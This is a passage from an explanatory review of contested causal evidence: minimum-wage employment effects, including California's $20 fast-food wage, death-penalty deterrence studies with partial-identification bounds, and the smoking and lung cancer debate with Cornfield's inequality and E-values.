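Neumark and Shirley (2021), in *Myth or Measurement*, collected 70 papers on American minimum wages published since 1992. For 57 of the papers, they emailed the researchers to ask which estimate best captured the paper's conclusion, and they got answers for 48. They chose the estimates themselves for the rest, which included 11 papers that Neumark or Shirley had written or co-written. Of all these estimates, 79 percent were negative and 46 percent were both negative and statistically significant at the 5 percent level, while only 4 percent were positive and significant. If minimum wages had no effect, about half of a set of independent estimates should be negative. These estimates are not independent, as Neumark and Shirley acknowledge, because many share data and authors. A bias common to many studies could also push most of the estimates below zero.

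Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, gathered 72 published studies from the United States, Canada and Europe to see how large the job losses were. The median own-wage elasticity was −0.13, which means that job losses cancel about 13 percent of the extra pay workers would have received if nobody had lost a job.

Most of Neumark and Shirley's figures are a different elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each 1 percent rise in the minimum wage itself. To convert it, one divides by the effect on the group's average wage:

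own-wage elasticity = (% change in employment ÷ % change in minimum wage) ÷ (% change in average wage ÷ % change in minimum wage)

Suppose a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage reduces employment by 1 percent in each of two groups of 100 workers. The average wage in both groups is $10 an hour, but many workers in the first group earn the minimum and few in the second do.

| | Many earn the minimum | Few earn the minimum |
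|---|---|---|
| Employment elasticity | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Rise in average wage | 5% | 1% |
| Own-wage elasticity | −0.1 ÷ 0.5 = −0.2 | −0.1 ÷ 0.1 = −1 |
| Group's hourly pay before | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Group's hourly pay after | 99 × $10.50 = $1,039.50 | 99 × $10.10 = $999.90 |

Workers in the left-hand column gain about $40 of a possible $50, while those in the right-hand column gain nothing as a group. Both results count the same in a tally of negative estimates.

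The reviews can therefore both be right, because most estimates in the studies they share are negative but the typical one is small. The two teams agreed on the sign of the effect in 33 of the 36 American studies that both reviews include. By Dube and Zipperer's coding, 64 percent of the 36 found job losses, but the median own-wage elasticity was only −0.20.

### What each review leaves out

Among published American studies, 28 percent of those in Neumark and Shirley's review found a positive effect, compared with 41 percent of those in Dube and Zipperer's. The gap comes from which studies each team included. Dube and Zipperer included 20 studies that Neumark and Shirley did not, 12 of them published in 2021 or later, and half of the 20 found a positive effect. Neumark and Shirley included 33 studies that Dube and Zipperer did not, and only 5 of those found a positive effect.

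Dube and Zipperer excluded 31 of those 33 because they had no usable estimate of the wage effect. They argue that if a study can't show that a law raised pay, it is hard to blame the law for a fall in employment. This is a reasonable requirement, but many of the excluded studies did not measure wages, which doesn't make their employment estimates wrong. One of them, by Jonathan Meer and Jeremy West, found an elasticity of −0.07 for the whole workforce. That is a very large loss, because few workers earn the minimum. If a 10 percent higher minimum raised the average wage of all workers by 0.5 percent, the own-wage elasticity would be −1.4. Neumark and Shirley included this study in their count, which doesn't reflect the size of its estimate, and Dube and Zipperer left it out of their median.

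The reviews also disagree about which workers to study. In Neumark and Shirley's data, the average elasticity was −0.24 for less-educated workers and −0.27 for workers whose own wages the law directly affected, but slightly positive for low-wage industries. Neumark and Shirley attribute the difference to substitution, since a study of restaurants will miss the loss when an older worker replaces a teenager. Dube and Zipperer prefer studies that cover most low-wage workers. The 21 they found had a median of 0.02, compared with −0.17 for the 51 studies of narrower groups. If employers mostly replace some low-paid workers with others, both patterns should appear. But substitution doesn't explain why directly affected workers had a negative average elasticity in one review while the broad groups, which include some of the same kinds of workers, had a median near zero in the other.

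Newer studies may deserve more weight because methods have improved. Dube and Zipperer report a median of −0.45 for studies published in the 2000s and 0.00 for those published since 2020. Neumark and Shirley found no trend in their own data, most of which predate 2021. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez would also dispute the premise, since they found job losses using the newer methods.

### Publication bias

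Neither review corrects for publication bias, the distortion that arises when some results are more likely to be published than others. Researchers usually look for it by comparing estimates with their standard errors. An estimate with a standard error of 0.02 is significant if it is below about −0.04, while one with a standard error of 0.10 has to be below about −0.20. If journals favoured significant job losses, the less precise studies in print would therefore show larger losses. A regression can measure the pattern:

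published estimate = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

If b₁ differs from zero, precision and results are related, which suggests selective publication. The constant b₀ is the predicted result of a perfectly precise study, and researchers often treat it as the corrected effect. For the two estimates above, b₁ is −2 and b₀ is zero, so the correction removes the entire estimated job loss.

Hristos Doucouliagos and T. D. Stanley applied this kind of test to American studies in 2009 and concluded that little or no job loss remained after correction. Neumark and Shirley object that research design can produce the same pattern. Suppose the true elasticity is −0.20. A careful design that uses little of the variation in minimum wages gives an estimate of −0.20, with a standard error of 0.10. A cruder design that uses all of the variation is biased toward zero by 0.16 and gives −0.04, with a standard error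 of 0.02. These are the same two points as before, so the correction again gives zero, even though the true elasticity is −0.20.

Dube and Zipperer agree that precision is a poor guide to accuracy, which is one reason they report a simple median. The objection is correct in principle, but in the best-known case in this literature, comparisons of neighbouring counties, which lose precision by discarding much of the variation in minimum wages, found smaller job losses than national regressions. If those comparisons are more accurate, they would tend to make publication bias harder to detect with the test.

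Neumark and Shirley report that later work by Wolfson and Belman (2019) found little publication bias in newer American studies and an elasticity of about −0.1 for teenagers and other low-skilled groups. Andrews and Kasy (2019) found some bias, but their only statistically significant evidence was that journals favoured significant results, whether positive or negative. That selection would still exaggerate a small job loss, because an imprecise study of a small effect is significant only when chance makes the effect look large.

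### California's $20 fast-food wage

In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour, while other restaurants kept the $16 minimum. The law covers chains with at least 60 locations in the United States, according to Altiorem's *Labor market effects of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage*, a summary of a paper by Dube. The new minimum was about 77 percent of the state's median hourly wage, well above earlier state increases by that measure, so both supporters and critics expected to learn from it.

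*Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* (Clemens, Edwards and Meer, 2025) estimated a loss of about 18,000 jobs in the first year. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) extends that analysis with a fourth author and reports that employment was about 3.5 percent lower after two years than it would otherwise have been. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) reports own-wage elasticities from −0.29 to +0.26 across 32 specifications. Reich and Sosinskiy found no job loss, according to *Economists warned California not to raise the minimum wage to $20* (Rogelberg, 2026).

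None of them found that average pay rose by close to 25 percent, the increase in the minimum wage. Many chains already paid more than $16. In-N-Out, for example, was offering new staff $17.50 in 2023. For Clemens's group, the table uses the pay increase of roughly 8 percent given in Marginal Revolution's *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026), a blog post that defends their findings. The last column combines the changes in pay and jobs, assuming hours per worker stayed the same.

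| Estimate | Average pay | Jobs | Own-wage elasticity | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemens and colleagues, two years | +8% | −3.5% | −0.44 | +4.2% |
| Dube, conventional comparison | +7.5% | −1.4% | −0.19 | +6.0% |
| Dube, reweighted comparison | +7% | −0.3% | −0.04 | +6.7% |
| Reich and Sosinskiy | +11% | 0% | 0 | +11% |

The loss of 18,000 jobs in the 2025 paper was a fall of 3.2 percent, which implies a workforce of about 560,000. In a workforce that size, the first three rows represent losses of about 20,000, 8,000 and 1,700 jobs. These differences matter, but every row implies that fast-food workers as a group earned more. Dube and Zipperer call an own-wage elasticity small if it is closer to zero than −0.4 and medium if it is between −0.4 and −0.8, so the largest loss in the table only just counts as medium. They admit that these labels are subjective.

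### Why the California estimates differ

Clemens's group and Dube both use the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW), a count of jobs from employers' payroll filings, and the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), which track people as they enter and leave jobs. Dube found more favourable results in the QWI and suggests that the QCEW's counting method explains the difference. The QCEW counts everyone on the payroll during the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. If one cashier quits during that period and another replaces her, the restaurant reports two workers for one position. Higher wages reduced turnover, so the count could fall even if every position remained filled.

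By a rough calculation, this could explain a large part of Dube's 1.4 percent loss but no more than about a quarter of the 3.5 percent loss. According to Altiorem, between 25 and 30 percent of workers left their jobs each quarter before the law, and the rate then fell by 3 to 6 percentage points. A two-week pay period is about two thirteenths of a quarter, so if every departing worker was replaced within the same period, the drop in turnover would lower the count by between 0.5 and 0.9 percent.

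Newer data also weaken the turnover explanation. Dube's QWI data ended in December 2024, nine months after the increase. Clemens's group found losses of 3 percent in the QCEW and 1.5 percent in the QWI after one year, but about 3.5 percent in both after two. If turnover were the main reason the two datasets differed, the gap between them should not have closed. If losses grow over time, a conventional difference-in-differences estimate would also show smaller losses than an estimate of the change at two years, because it averages all the quarters after the law.

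The choice of comparison states matters more. The 2025 paper compared California's fast-food sector with the same sector in the rest of the country, from September 2023, when the governor signed the law, to September 2024. Fast-food employment in California fell by 2.7 percent relative to the other states. Adjusting for earlier trends increased the loss to 3.2 percent, because California's fast-food employment had previously been growing faster than elsewhere. Subtracting the changes in industries with few minimum-wage workers increased it further, so a general slump in California is unlikely to explain that year's loss.

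Dube compared California only with the 20 states where fast-food workers still had the federal minimum of $7.25, which excludes states that were raising their own minimums. He then used synthetic difference-in-differences, which reweights the comparison states and earlier quarters to match California's path before the law. The reweighting reduced the estimated loss from 1.4 to 0.3 percent, whereas the trend adjustment in the 2025 paper increased it.

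Neither adjustment is obviously right. Extending an old trend assumes that it would have continued, and Dube's method assumes that states whose employment used to move with California's would have kept doing so. Idaho and Utah make up 83 percent of his comparison, so a local boom or slump in those two small states could shift the estimate by a percentage point, as large as the difference between his two results. The argument has continued, with Dube's paper discussing the 2025 estimates and Clemens's group responding in its revision and in a separate paper.

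Reich and Sosinskiy instead used private data, which Rogelberg reports included pay data from Glassdoor and the payment company Square, and mobile-phone locations showing how many workers entered fast-food restaurants. Pandit (2025), in *Simply Can’t Wait*, also used location data, counting devices that stayed for more than four hours, but estimated that on-site staffing fell by 8 percent. He compared fast-food chains with full-service restaurants and shops in California counties that had no wage laws of their own. The full-service restaurants and shops may have gained customers or staff from the chains, which would exaggerate the estimated loss. His figure is also not a direct count of jobs, because a worker whose shift was cut to three hours would no longer be counted.

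The two camps also disagree about prices. Reich estimates that they rose by 1.5 percent. By his reckoning, labour makes up 30 percent of a restaurant's costs, so 11 percent higher pay raises total costs by about 3 percent, half of which customers pay. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices*, found that restaurant prices in four Californian metropolitan areas rose by 3.3 to 3.6 percent relative to 17 areas elsewhere. Marginal Revolution argues that price increases of this size fit the estimated job losses. But if labour is 30 percent of costs, an 8 percent rise in pay would raise the chains' costs by only 2.4 percent, and the price index also covers restaurants that the law exempted. Clemens's group suggests that those restaurants raised prices too and that the chains changed how they produced food. Alternatively, restaurant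 prices in California may have been rising faster for an unrelated reason, although the group found no similar increase in the prices of groceries or other goods.

### What economists say when asked

In 2015 the University of Chicago's business school asked a panel of leading economists whether they agreed that raising the federal minimum wage to $15 by 2020 would substantially reduce employment among low-wage workers. According to Neumark and Shirley, the answers were roughly symmetric around "uncertain". They point out that "substantially" is ambiguous, since an economist who expected a small loss could reasonably disagree. The question also concerned a much larger increase than most that economists had studied.

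Four years later, scores of economists, including the Nobel laureates Angus Deaton and Peter Diamond, signed a letter saying that earlier, modest increases had done little or no harm to low-wage employment. We can't infer from the letter what share of economists held this view, because only those who agreed had a reason to sign. The letter is also consistent with the poll, since someone can believe that modest increases did little or no harm and still be unsure about $15.

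### Facts and values

Public arguments about the California law often sound more certain than the estimates allow. *What Fox News won't report* (2026), from the Office of the Governor of California, presents Reich's result as "ZERO job loss" in the headline and as "virtually no negative impact" on prices or unemployment in the text. Other commentators disagree mainly about what a small job loss would mean, and their descriptions can be true of the same numbers. The Sling's *Was California's 2024 Minimum Wage Increase for Fast-Food Workers Bad Economic Policy?* argues that a slight fall in employment would not mean that the law harmed workers overall. Reason, a libertarian magazine, describes the law as a transfer of wealth from workers who lost their jobs to those who kept them.

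Suppose 1,000 fast-food workers each earned $100 a day before the law. Under the two-year estimate from Clemens's group, 965 of them gain $8 a day each, or $7,720 in total, and the other 35 lose their jobs and a total of $3,500 a day. Under Dube's reweighted estimate, 997 gain $7 each, or $6,979, and 3 lose their jobs and a total of $300. Anyone who values each dollar equally would conclude from either estimate that the workers gained overall. Someone who gives a dollar lost through unemployment three times the weight of a dollar gained in higher pay would conclude that the workers lost overall under the first estimate, where the weighted loss is $10,500, but gained under the second, where it is $900.

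The factual dispute changes the verdict only for people whose weight on lost pay is between about 2.2 and 23. Both estimates support the law at lower weights and count against it at higher ones, so further research on jobs would not settle the matter for people outside that range. The calculation leaves out customers, who pay higher prices, and owners, who may earn less. It also treats every lost job as a lost income. In an industry where a quarter of the staff leave every three months, employers can cut 3.5 percent of jobs without dismissing anyone, and the people who lose out are those who would have been hired.

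## Capital punishment and homicide: how much the answer depends on assumptions

Donohue and Wolfers (2006), in *Uses and Abuses of Empirical Evidence in the Death Penalty Debate*, concluded that only an experiment that chose at random which states execute murderers could clearly show whether executions change the homicide rate. No government would run that experiment, so researchers have to work with the history of American laws and executions. They have not agreed even on whether executions raise or lower the homicide rate.

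The case for deterrence is that people commit fewer murders when the penalty is harsher, provided they fear execution more than life in prison. The opposing argument, known as brutalisation, is that executions make life seem less valuable and deadly revenge seem acceptable. Either effect would be hard to see because executions are so rare. In 2003 there were 16,503 homicides in the United States, courts sentenced 144 people to death, and states executed 65 of the 3,374 prisoners on death row. If each execution had prevented eight homicides, together they would have prevented 520, or about 3 percent of the total, which is smaller than the 8 percent fall in the national homicide rate between 1975 and 1977.

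### Eight lives per execution

The figure of eight comes from Ehrlich (1975), *The Deterrent Effect of Capital Punishment*. Before him, the sociologist Thorsten Sellin had compared homicide rates in neighbouring states from 1920 to 1963 and found no sign of deterrence. Ehrlich rejected that method and fitted an economic model of crime to national figures for 1933 to 1967. He estimated that each execution had saved seven or eight potential victims. The US Solicitor General, Robert Bork, cited the result to the Supreme Court, which had struck down the existing death penalty laws in 1972. In 1976 the court upheld new ones in *Gregg v. Georgia*, though it said it had not relied on the statistics. Fagan (2006), in *Death and Deterrence Redux*, acknowledges that Ehrlich had qualified his conclusions carefully. The slogan left those qualifications out.

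Peter Passell and John Taylor found in 1977 that the estimated deterrent effect disappeared when they fitted the same model only to data from 1935 to 1962, leaving out the later years. Executions nearly stopped in the 1960s while homicides rose sharply, and national data cannot separate the effect of ending executions from the effects of everything else that changed in that decade. Canada has executed nobody since 1962, yet its homicide rate moved closely with the American one both before and after the United States brought back the death penalty.

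### Saving 18 lives or costing 18

After 1976, states differed in whether they had a death penalty and how often they used it, so economists could turn from national totals to panels of states. Hashem Dezhbakhsh and Joanna Shepherd compared homicide rates before and after each change in a state's law between 1960 and 2000. Homicide rose after abolition and fell after reinstatement, which they took as strong evidence of deterrence. Donohue and Wolfers repeated the calculation and added the states that had not made the same change that year. The table shows the average change from one year before to one year after:

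| | States that changed their law | Other states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition | +10.1% | +8.7% | +1.4 |
| Reinstatement | −6.3% | −7.5% | +1.2 |

Taken literally, the difference-in-differences estimates in the last column imply that both abolishing and restoring the death penalty increased homicide, but both estimates could easily be due to chance.

Dezhbakhsh, Shepherd and Paul Rubin used a more elaborate method on county data from 1977 to 1996. States that execute more people may also impose longer sentences, so the researchers used instrumental variables, which are factors that change the use of the death penalty but affect homicide in no other way. They chose police payrolls, court spending, prison admissions and the Republican share of the presidential vote. In their preferred estimate, each execution saves 18 lives, after subtracting the prisoner's own.

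In the study's text, the Republican vote was one variable, the share in the most recent election. In the computer code, it was six variables, one for each election, so its effect could differ between elections. When Donohue and Wolfers ran the version described in the text, the estimate changed from 18 lives saved to 18 lives lost. They did not claim that either version was right. Across the study's six models, leaving out Texas gave estimates ranging from 42 lives lost to 34 saved, and leaving out California gave estimates from 29 lost to 33 saved.

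One version of a fragile estimate might still be correct, but two further tests are more damaging. Donohue and Wolfers first applied the model to states in years when they had no death penalty. A state that executes nobody cannot save lives by executing people, so this negative control should have shown no effect, but five of the six models still showed lives saved. They then gave each county the homicide record of another county chosen at random, which removed any real link between executions and homicides, and repeated this 1,000 times. An effect at least as large as the published one, in either direction, appeared in 56 percent of the runs, although the published standard error implied that this should almost never happen.

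The standard error was too small because its calculation treated tens of thousands of county records as independent. Counties in one state share the same execution rate and many of the same influences on crime, and each year resembles the last. With both problems corrected, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 82 additional murders to 119 lives saved per execution.

In defense of deterrence, Shepherd told Congress that every modern economic study of the previous decade had found a deterrent effect, although a 2003 study by Lawrence Katz, Steven Levitt and Ellen Shustorovich had found no robust evidence of one. She also argued that executions deter only above a certain number, which would explain why the effect appeared in some states and not in others. Such a threshold is possible, but the negative control suggests that the differences between states could just as well be noise. The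 results without Texas support her side better. When Donohue and Wolfers dropped the state from another of her models, the estimate stayed at about 7 lives saved but became less precise, with an interval from 1 life lost to 15.5 saved.

That model used the number of executions in each state without adjusting for the state's size, which implied that one execution would prevent fifty homicides in California but less than one in Wyoming. Dividing executions by the number of prisoners reduced the estimated effect to almost exactly zero.

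Longer records give a narrower range. Donohue and Wolfers extended Katz and his colleagues' data and fitted eight models to each of three periods, the longest from 1934 to 2000. None of the 24 confidence intervals went above 2.2 lives saved per execution, far below Ehrlich's figure. Donohue and Wolfers concluded that the effect is not large but that its direction is unknown. Even the conclusion that the effect is not large assumes that, after the models' adjustments, states with more executions would otherwise have had the same homicide trends as other states.

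### The National Research Council's verdict

The US National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) went further, concluding that the research since *Gregg* is not informative about whether capital punishment increases homicide, decreases it or has no effect, and that none of these claims should influence policy. An earlier panel reached much the same view in 1978.

One of the committee's reasons is that no study it reviewed had measured the severity of the punishments murderers would get without the death penalty, often life without parole. The useful question is how much the death penalty deters compared with those punishments. Their severity is also a confounder, because it probably varies with the use of the death penalty, as the same political mood can produce both.

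The committee also objected that nobody knows how potential murderers judge the risk of execution. States had executed only 15 percent of the people they sentenced to death since 1976, and even a well-informed researcher has trouble computing the odds for a new offender. Studies estimated the risk by dividing executions by earlier death sentences, by prisoners or by homicides, with very different results. No evidence showed that any of these ratios matched what people believed. Every study also relied on strong assumptions that the data could not confirm, such as that a law has the same effect in every state.

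The National Research Council stressed that a lack of evidence of deterrence is not evidence that the death penalty fails to deter. It did not examine the moral arguments, the cost or the risk of executing innocent people. It was more hopeful than the 1978 panel about future research. It recommended collecting data on other punishments, studying how offenders perceive risk, and using methods that rest on weaker assumptions.

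### Three answers from four numbers

Manski and Pepper (2011), in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, a working paper that shares its title with the Council's report and appeared in a journal in 2013, show what such a method looks like. They needed only two years of data. In 1975 no state could legally use the death penalty. By 1977, 32 states with 70 percent of the population had restored it. (They count the District of Columbia as a state.) Homicides per 100,000 residents were:

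| | 1975 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| States that restored the death penalty | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| States that did not | 8.0 | 6.9 |

These four numbers give three estimates of what the laws did:

| Method | Calculation | Effect | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 9.7 − 10.3 | −0.6 | Without the laws, the rate in the restoring states would have stayed at 10.3 |
| Across states in 1977 | 9.7 − 6.9 | +2.8 | Without the laws, both groups would have had the same rate |
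| Difference-in-differences | (9.7 − 10.3) − (6.9 − 8.0) | +0.5 | Without the laws, both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount |

The data cast doubt on the first two assumptions. Homicide fell by 1.1 in the states that changed nothing, so it might well have fallen in the others without the laws. The groups already differed by 2.3 in 1975, when neither had the death penalty. The assumption of parallel trends is more plausible, but it can't be tested with only two years of data. Treating +0.5 as the effect for the whole country also requires assuming that the laws would have had the same effect in the states that rejected them.

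All three estimates measure the effect of having a death penalty law, whereas Ehrlich estimated the effect of an execution. American states executed only one person in 1977, so a deterrent effect that depends on regular executions would not show up in these estimates.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

Partial identification means working out every value of an effect that is consistent with the data and a stated set of assumptions. The result is a range, whose ends are called bounds. Suppose a share p of the population lives in states with the law, where the homicide rate is a, and the rate elsewhere is b. Nobody can observe the rate that the first group would have had without the law, or that the second would have had with it. If each of these lies between 0 and some maximum M, then:

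lowest effect = p × a − [(1 − p) × b + p × M]

highest effect = [p × a + (1 − p) × M] − (1 − p) × b

With no assumptions at all, M is 100,000, since a state cannot have more victims than residents, and the range is useless. Manski and Pepper set M at 35, just above the highest rate in any state in either year, which was 32.8. For 1977:

average rate if every state had the law = 0.7 × 9.7 + 0.3 × (0 to 35) = 6.8 to 17.3

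average rate if no state had it = 0.3 × 6.9 + 0.7 × (0 to 35) = 2.1 to 26.6

The effect is therefore between 6.8 − 26.6 = −19.8 and 17.3 − 2.1 = +15.2. The range is always M wide and always includes zero, so the data alone can never show whether the laws increase or reduce homicide. Manski and Pepper left out sampling error, so the range is not a confidence interval, and observing more people would not narrow it.

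Additional assumptions do narrow it. In 1975 no state had the law, so the average rate without it is known to be 9.6, and the average with it could be anything from 0 to 35. That gives a range of −9.6 to +25.4. If the effect was the same in both years, it must lie in both ranges. Each row below keeps the assumptions above it, except that the fourth replaces the third:

| Added assumption | Range of the effect |
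|---|---|
| Unobserved average rates are at most 35 | −19.8 to +15.2 |
| The effect was the same in 1975 and 1977 | −9.6 to +15.2 |
| Other causes changed the national rate by between −5 and +3 | −5.8 to +12.7 |
| Other causes did not change the national rate | −2.8 to +7.7 |
| Unobserved average rates are between 2 and 15 | −2.2 to +1.7 |

The fourth row assumes that nothing else changed the national homicide rate, so the rate would still have been 9.6 in 1977 without the laws. Subtracting 9.6 from the range of 6.8 to 17.3 gives an effect between −2.8 and 7.7. Even the small range in the last row corresponds to anywhere from roughly 4,800 fewer homicides a year to 3,700 more, because the United States had about 220 million people in 1977.

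A different set of assumptions can determine whether the laws raised or lowered the homicide rate. Suppose that the laws had the same effect in all four regions, and that other causes changed the rate by the same amount in each. If those causes lowered the rate by 1.0, the laws raised it by 0.4. If they raised it by 1.0, the laws lowered it by 1.6. The estimated effect changes sign when the underlying trend is about −0.5. Under these assumptions, two people who disagree about whether homicide was already falling slightly in the mid-1970s must also disagree about whether the death penalty deters murder, and more careful arithmetic cannot settle their disagreement.

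### Whether a range is any use

Many economists dislike this approach. When Manski presented early results in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." A governor must either sign a death penalty bill or veto it, and a range that includes both large benefits and large harms seems not to help with that choice. The widest bounds also include implausible outcomes. For the effect to be −19.8, the homicide rate in the 32 states would have had to reach 35 per 100,000 without the laws, and the other states would have had to eliminate homicide entirely by adopting them.

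Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, replies that a single number is no help if the assumptions behind it are not credible. He finds little evidence that the public cannot cope with uncertainty. Acting as if one estimate were true makes a decision simpler but can make it worse, and officials who think they know the answer have no reason to fund better research. This reply is persuasive for the death penalty, where a consultant asked for a single estimate could have reported 18 lives saved or 18 lives lost, depending on how they coded the Republican vote.

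Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, adds that governments can choose a policy without first deciding which theory is true. One rule, minimax regret, picks the option whose largest possible loss relative to the best choice is smallest. Suppose a government cares only about homicides and must impose the law everywhere or nowhere. If it accepts the range of −2.8 to +7.7, the law could add up to 7.7 homicides per 100,000, while rejecting it could miss a reduction of up to 2.8, so the rule rejects the law. With the range of −2.2 to +1.7, the same rule favours it. The choice therefore still depends on whether unobserved homicide rates could have been as high as 35 or only 15.

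## Smoking and hormone therapy: a dispute that was settled and one that was narrowed

No trial has ever assigned people at random to smoke for thirty years, and no ethics committee would allow one. Like researchers who study the death penalty, those who studied smoking and lung cancer therefore had no randomized trials to rely on. Yet by the mid-1960s, about fifteen years after the first large studies, nearly all of them agreed that cigarettes cause lung cancer.

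### Doll and Hill's patients

In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, and others suspected car exhaust, road dust or tobacco. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) reported a case-control study, which compares the past of people who have a disease with that of people who do not. Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals and, for each one, a patient of the same sex and similar age who did not have cancer.

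| | Lung cancer patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Men who had never smoked regularly | 2 of 649 (0.3%) | 27 of 649 (4.2%) |
| Women who had never smoked regularly | 19 of 60 (31.7%) | 32 of 60 (53.3%) |
| Male smokers on 25 or more cigarettes a day | 26.0% | 13.5% |

For a rare disease, the odds ratio from such a study approximates the risk ratio, also called the relative risk. For men it is:

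(647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27) ≈ 14

For women it is about 2.5. The figure for men is very imprecise because it depends on only two non-smokers with cancer, but the risk also rose steadily with the amount smoked. Doll and Hill estimated that people who smoked about 3, 10, 20, 35 and 60 cigarettes a day had 6, 19, 26, 49 and 65 times the risk of non-smokers. They called these figures speculative because they had to assume that their other London patients smoked as much as Londoners in general.

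The interviewers nearly always knew who had lung cancer, so they might have questioned those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill had a good check on this in 209 other patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. Those patients reported smoking about as much as everyone else without the disease, so this negative control showed no sign of bias.

Doll and Hill then considered whether cancer might cause smoking and rejected the idea because the smoking always came first. They could not think of anything that would lead people both to take up smoking and to develop cancer 20 to 50 years later. They concluded that smoking was an important cause of the disease.

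### Fisher's objection

R. A. Fisher, the British statistician and geneticist who had developed the theory of randomised experiments, thought it was premature to conclude that smoking causes cancer. *Cancer and Smoking*, his pair of letters from 1957, argued that an association observed without an experiment always leaves two other explanations open. The early stages of cancer might make people want to smoke, or the same genes might influence both smoking and cancer.

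In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, Fisher (1958) supported the second explanation with data on male twins in Germany. Smoking habits differed distinctly in 12 of 51 pairs of identical twins (24 percent) but in 16 of 31 pairs of fraternal twins (52 percent). Fisher inferred that genes considerably influence smoking. He also pointed to an oddity in Doll and Hill's results, in which smokers with lung cancer were less likely than other smokers to say that they inhaled (62 percent compared with 67 percent).

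The oddity was weak evidence, because when Doll and Hill compared the lung cancer patients with everyone else they had interviewed, allowing for age and sex, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The twin evidence supported only half of Fisher's argument. It suggested that genes affect smoking, but to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer, those genes would also have to affect lung cancer, and Fisher said only that one would expect this.

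Commentators have looked for Fisher's motive. StatsChat (2013), a statistics blog, notes that he was a heavy smoker, and *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) suggests that his conservative politics played a part. But his logic was sound, because Doll and Hill's failure to think of a common cause did not prove there was none.

### How strong a common cause would have to be

In 1959 Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, replied by working out what a common cause would have to look like. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene produces all of the extra cancer. People with the gene have a risk of r₁, and people without it have a lower risk of r₀. A share p₁ of smokers and a share p₀ of non-smokers carry the gene. Then:

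smokers' risk = r₀ + p₁ × (r₁ − r₀)

non-smokers' risk = r₀ + p₀ × (r₁ − r₀)

The relative risk, RR, is the first line divided by the second. If people without the gene never get lung cancer, r₀ is zero and the ratio is exactly p₁ ÷ p₀. If r₀ is above zero, it adds the same amount to both lines, which brings the ratio closer to 1. Therefore:

p₁ ÷ p₀ ≥ RR

If smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, the gene can explain the whole association only if it is at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10 percent of non-smokers carry it, at least 90 percent of smokers must carry it too. If 12 percent of non-smokers carry it, the gene cannot explain the whole association, because at least 108 percent of smokers would have to carry it.

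The gene must also multiply a person's risk by at least nine, because both groups' risks lie between r₀ and r₁ and so their ratio can't exceed r₁ ÷ r₀. Cornfield and colleagues observed that nobody had found or even suggested such a factor. Fisher's twin data made it likely that genes affect smoking to some degree, but a gene nine times as common in smokers as in nonsmokers would require a far stronger effect.

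Even a gene that just met both conditions would fall short. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived the largest relative risk that confounding can create. If a is p₁ ÷ p₀ and b is r₁ ÷ r₀, it is:

largest RR = (a × b) ÷ (a + b − 1)

Confounding reaches this maximum when every smoker carries the gene. With a and b both equal to 9, the result is 81 ÷ 17, or about 4.8. To find how strong the two links must be to produce a given relative risk, one sets a and b to the same value, E, and solves E² ÷ (2E − 1) = RR:

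E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Epidemiologists call E the E-value. For a protective effect, they first replace the relative risk with 1 ÷ RR.

| Relative risk | E-value |
|---|---|
| 9 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 3.4 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 |

To explain away a relative risk of 9, a confounder would have to be 17.5 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers and multiply the risk of cancer by 17.5, or have one weaker link and an even stronger one. For a relative risk of 1.2, both figures fall to 1.7. Exercise, income or education could easily have links that strong, and several weaker confounders can add up to the same bias. This threshold, called the E-value, is about 1.6 for the pooled cohort estimate for replacing saturated with polyunsaturated fat, a ratio of 0.87.

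Enlarging the sample does not raise an estimate's E-value. But a low E-value does not show that the effect is false. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) points out that the E-value is only a threshold. It gives how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away the estimate, but not how likely such a confounder is.

### Evidence that a gene could not easily explain

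Cornfield's inequality ruled out weak confounders, but not an extremely strong one that nobody had discovered. Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, had already conceded that a mathematical proof would never be possible. He thought that action against smoking required strong signs that smoking was an important cause, and that any other main cause had to be highly improbable. He wrote that another cause became less probable the longer people searched for one without success.

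Cohort studies soon supplied part of what he wanted. They record smoking before anyone falls ill, so a diagnosis cannot influence the answers. Doll and Hill recruited about 40,000 British doctors, and others followed large groups of Americans. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a history of how official American committees judged causes, the 1964 report combined seven cohorts in which smokers died of lung cancer at an average of 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. The lowest of the seven ratios was 4.9, which has an E-value above 9. The committee set aside two studies of tobacco workers that found no excess deaths, because they had compared the workers with the general public, which includes people too ill to work, and had not recorded who smoked.

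The genetic explanation also fit poorly with the evidence on dose and quitting. Risk rises with the number of cigarettes smoked, so the gene would have to be more common, or more dangerous, at every step from 3 cigarettes a day to 60. People who stop smoking have a lower risk than those who continue, and the difference grows over the years, although their genes stay the same. Fisher's supporters could answer that people with safer genes find it easier to quit, but then those who quit earliest would need to have the safest genes.

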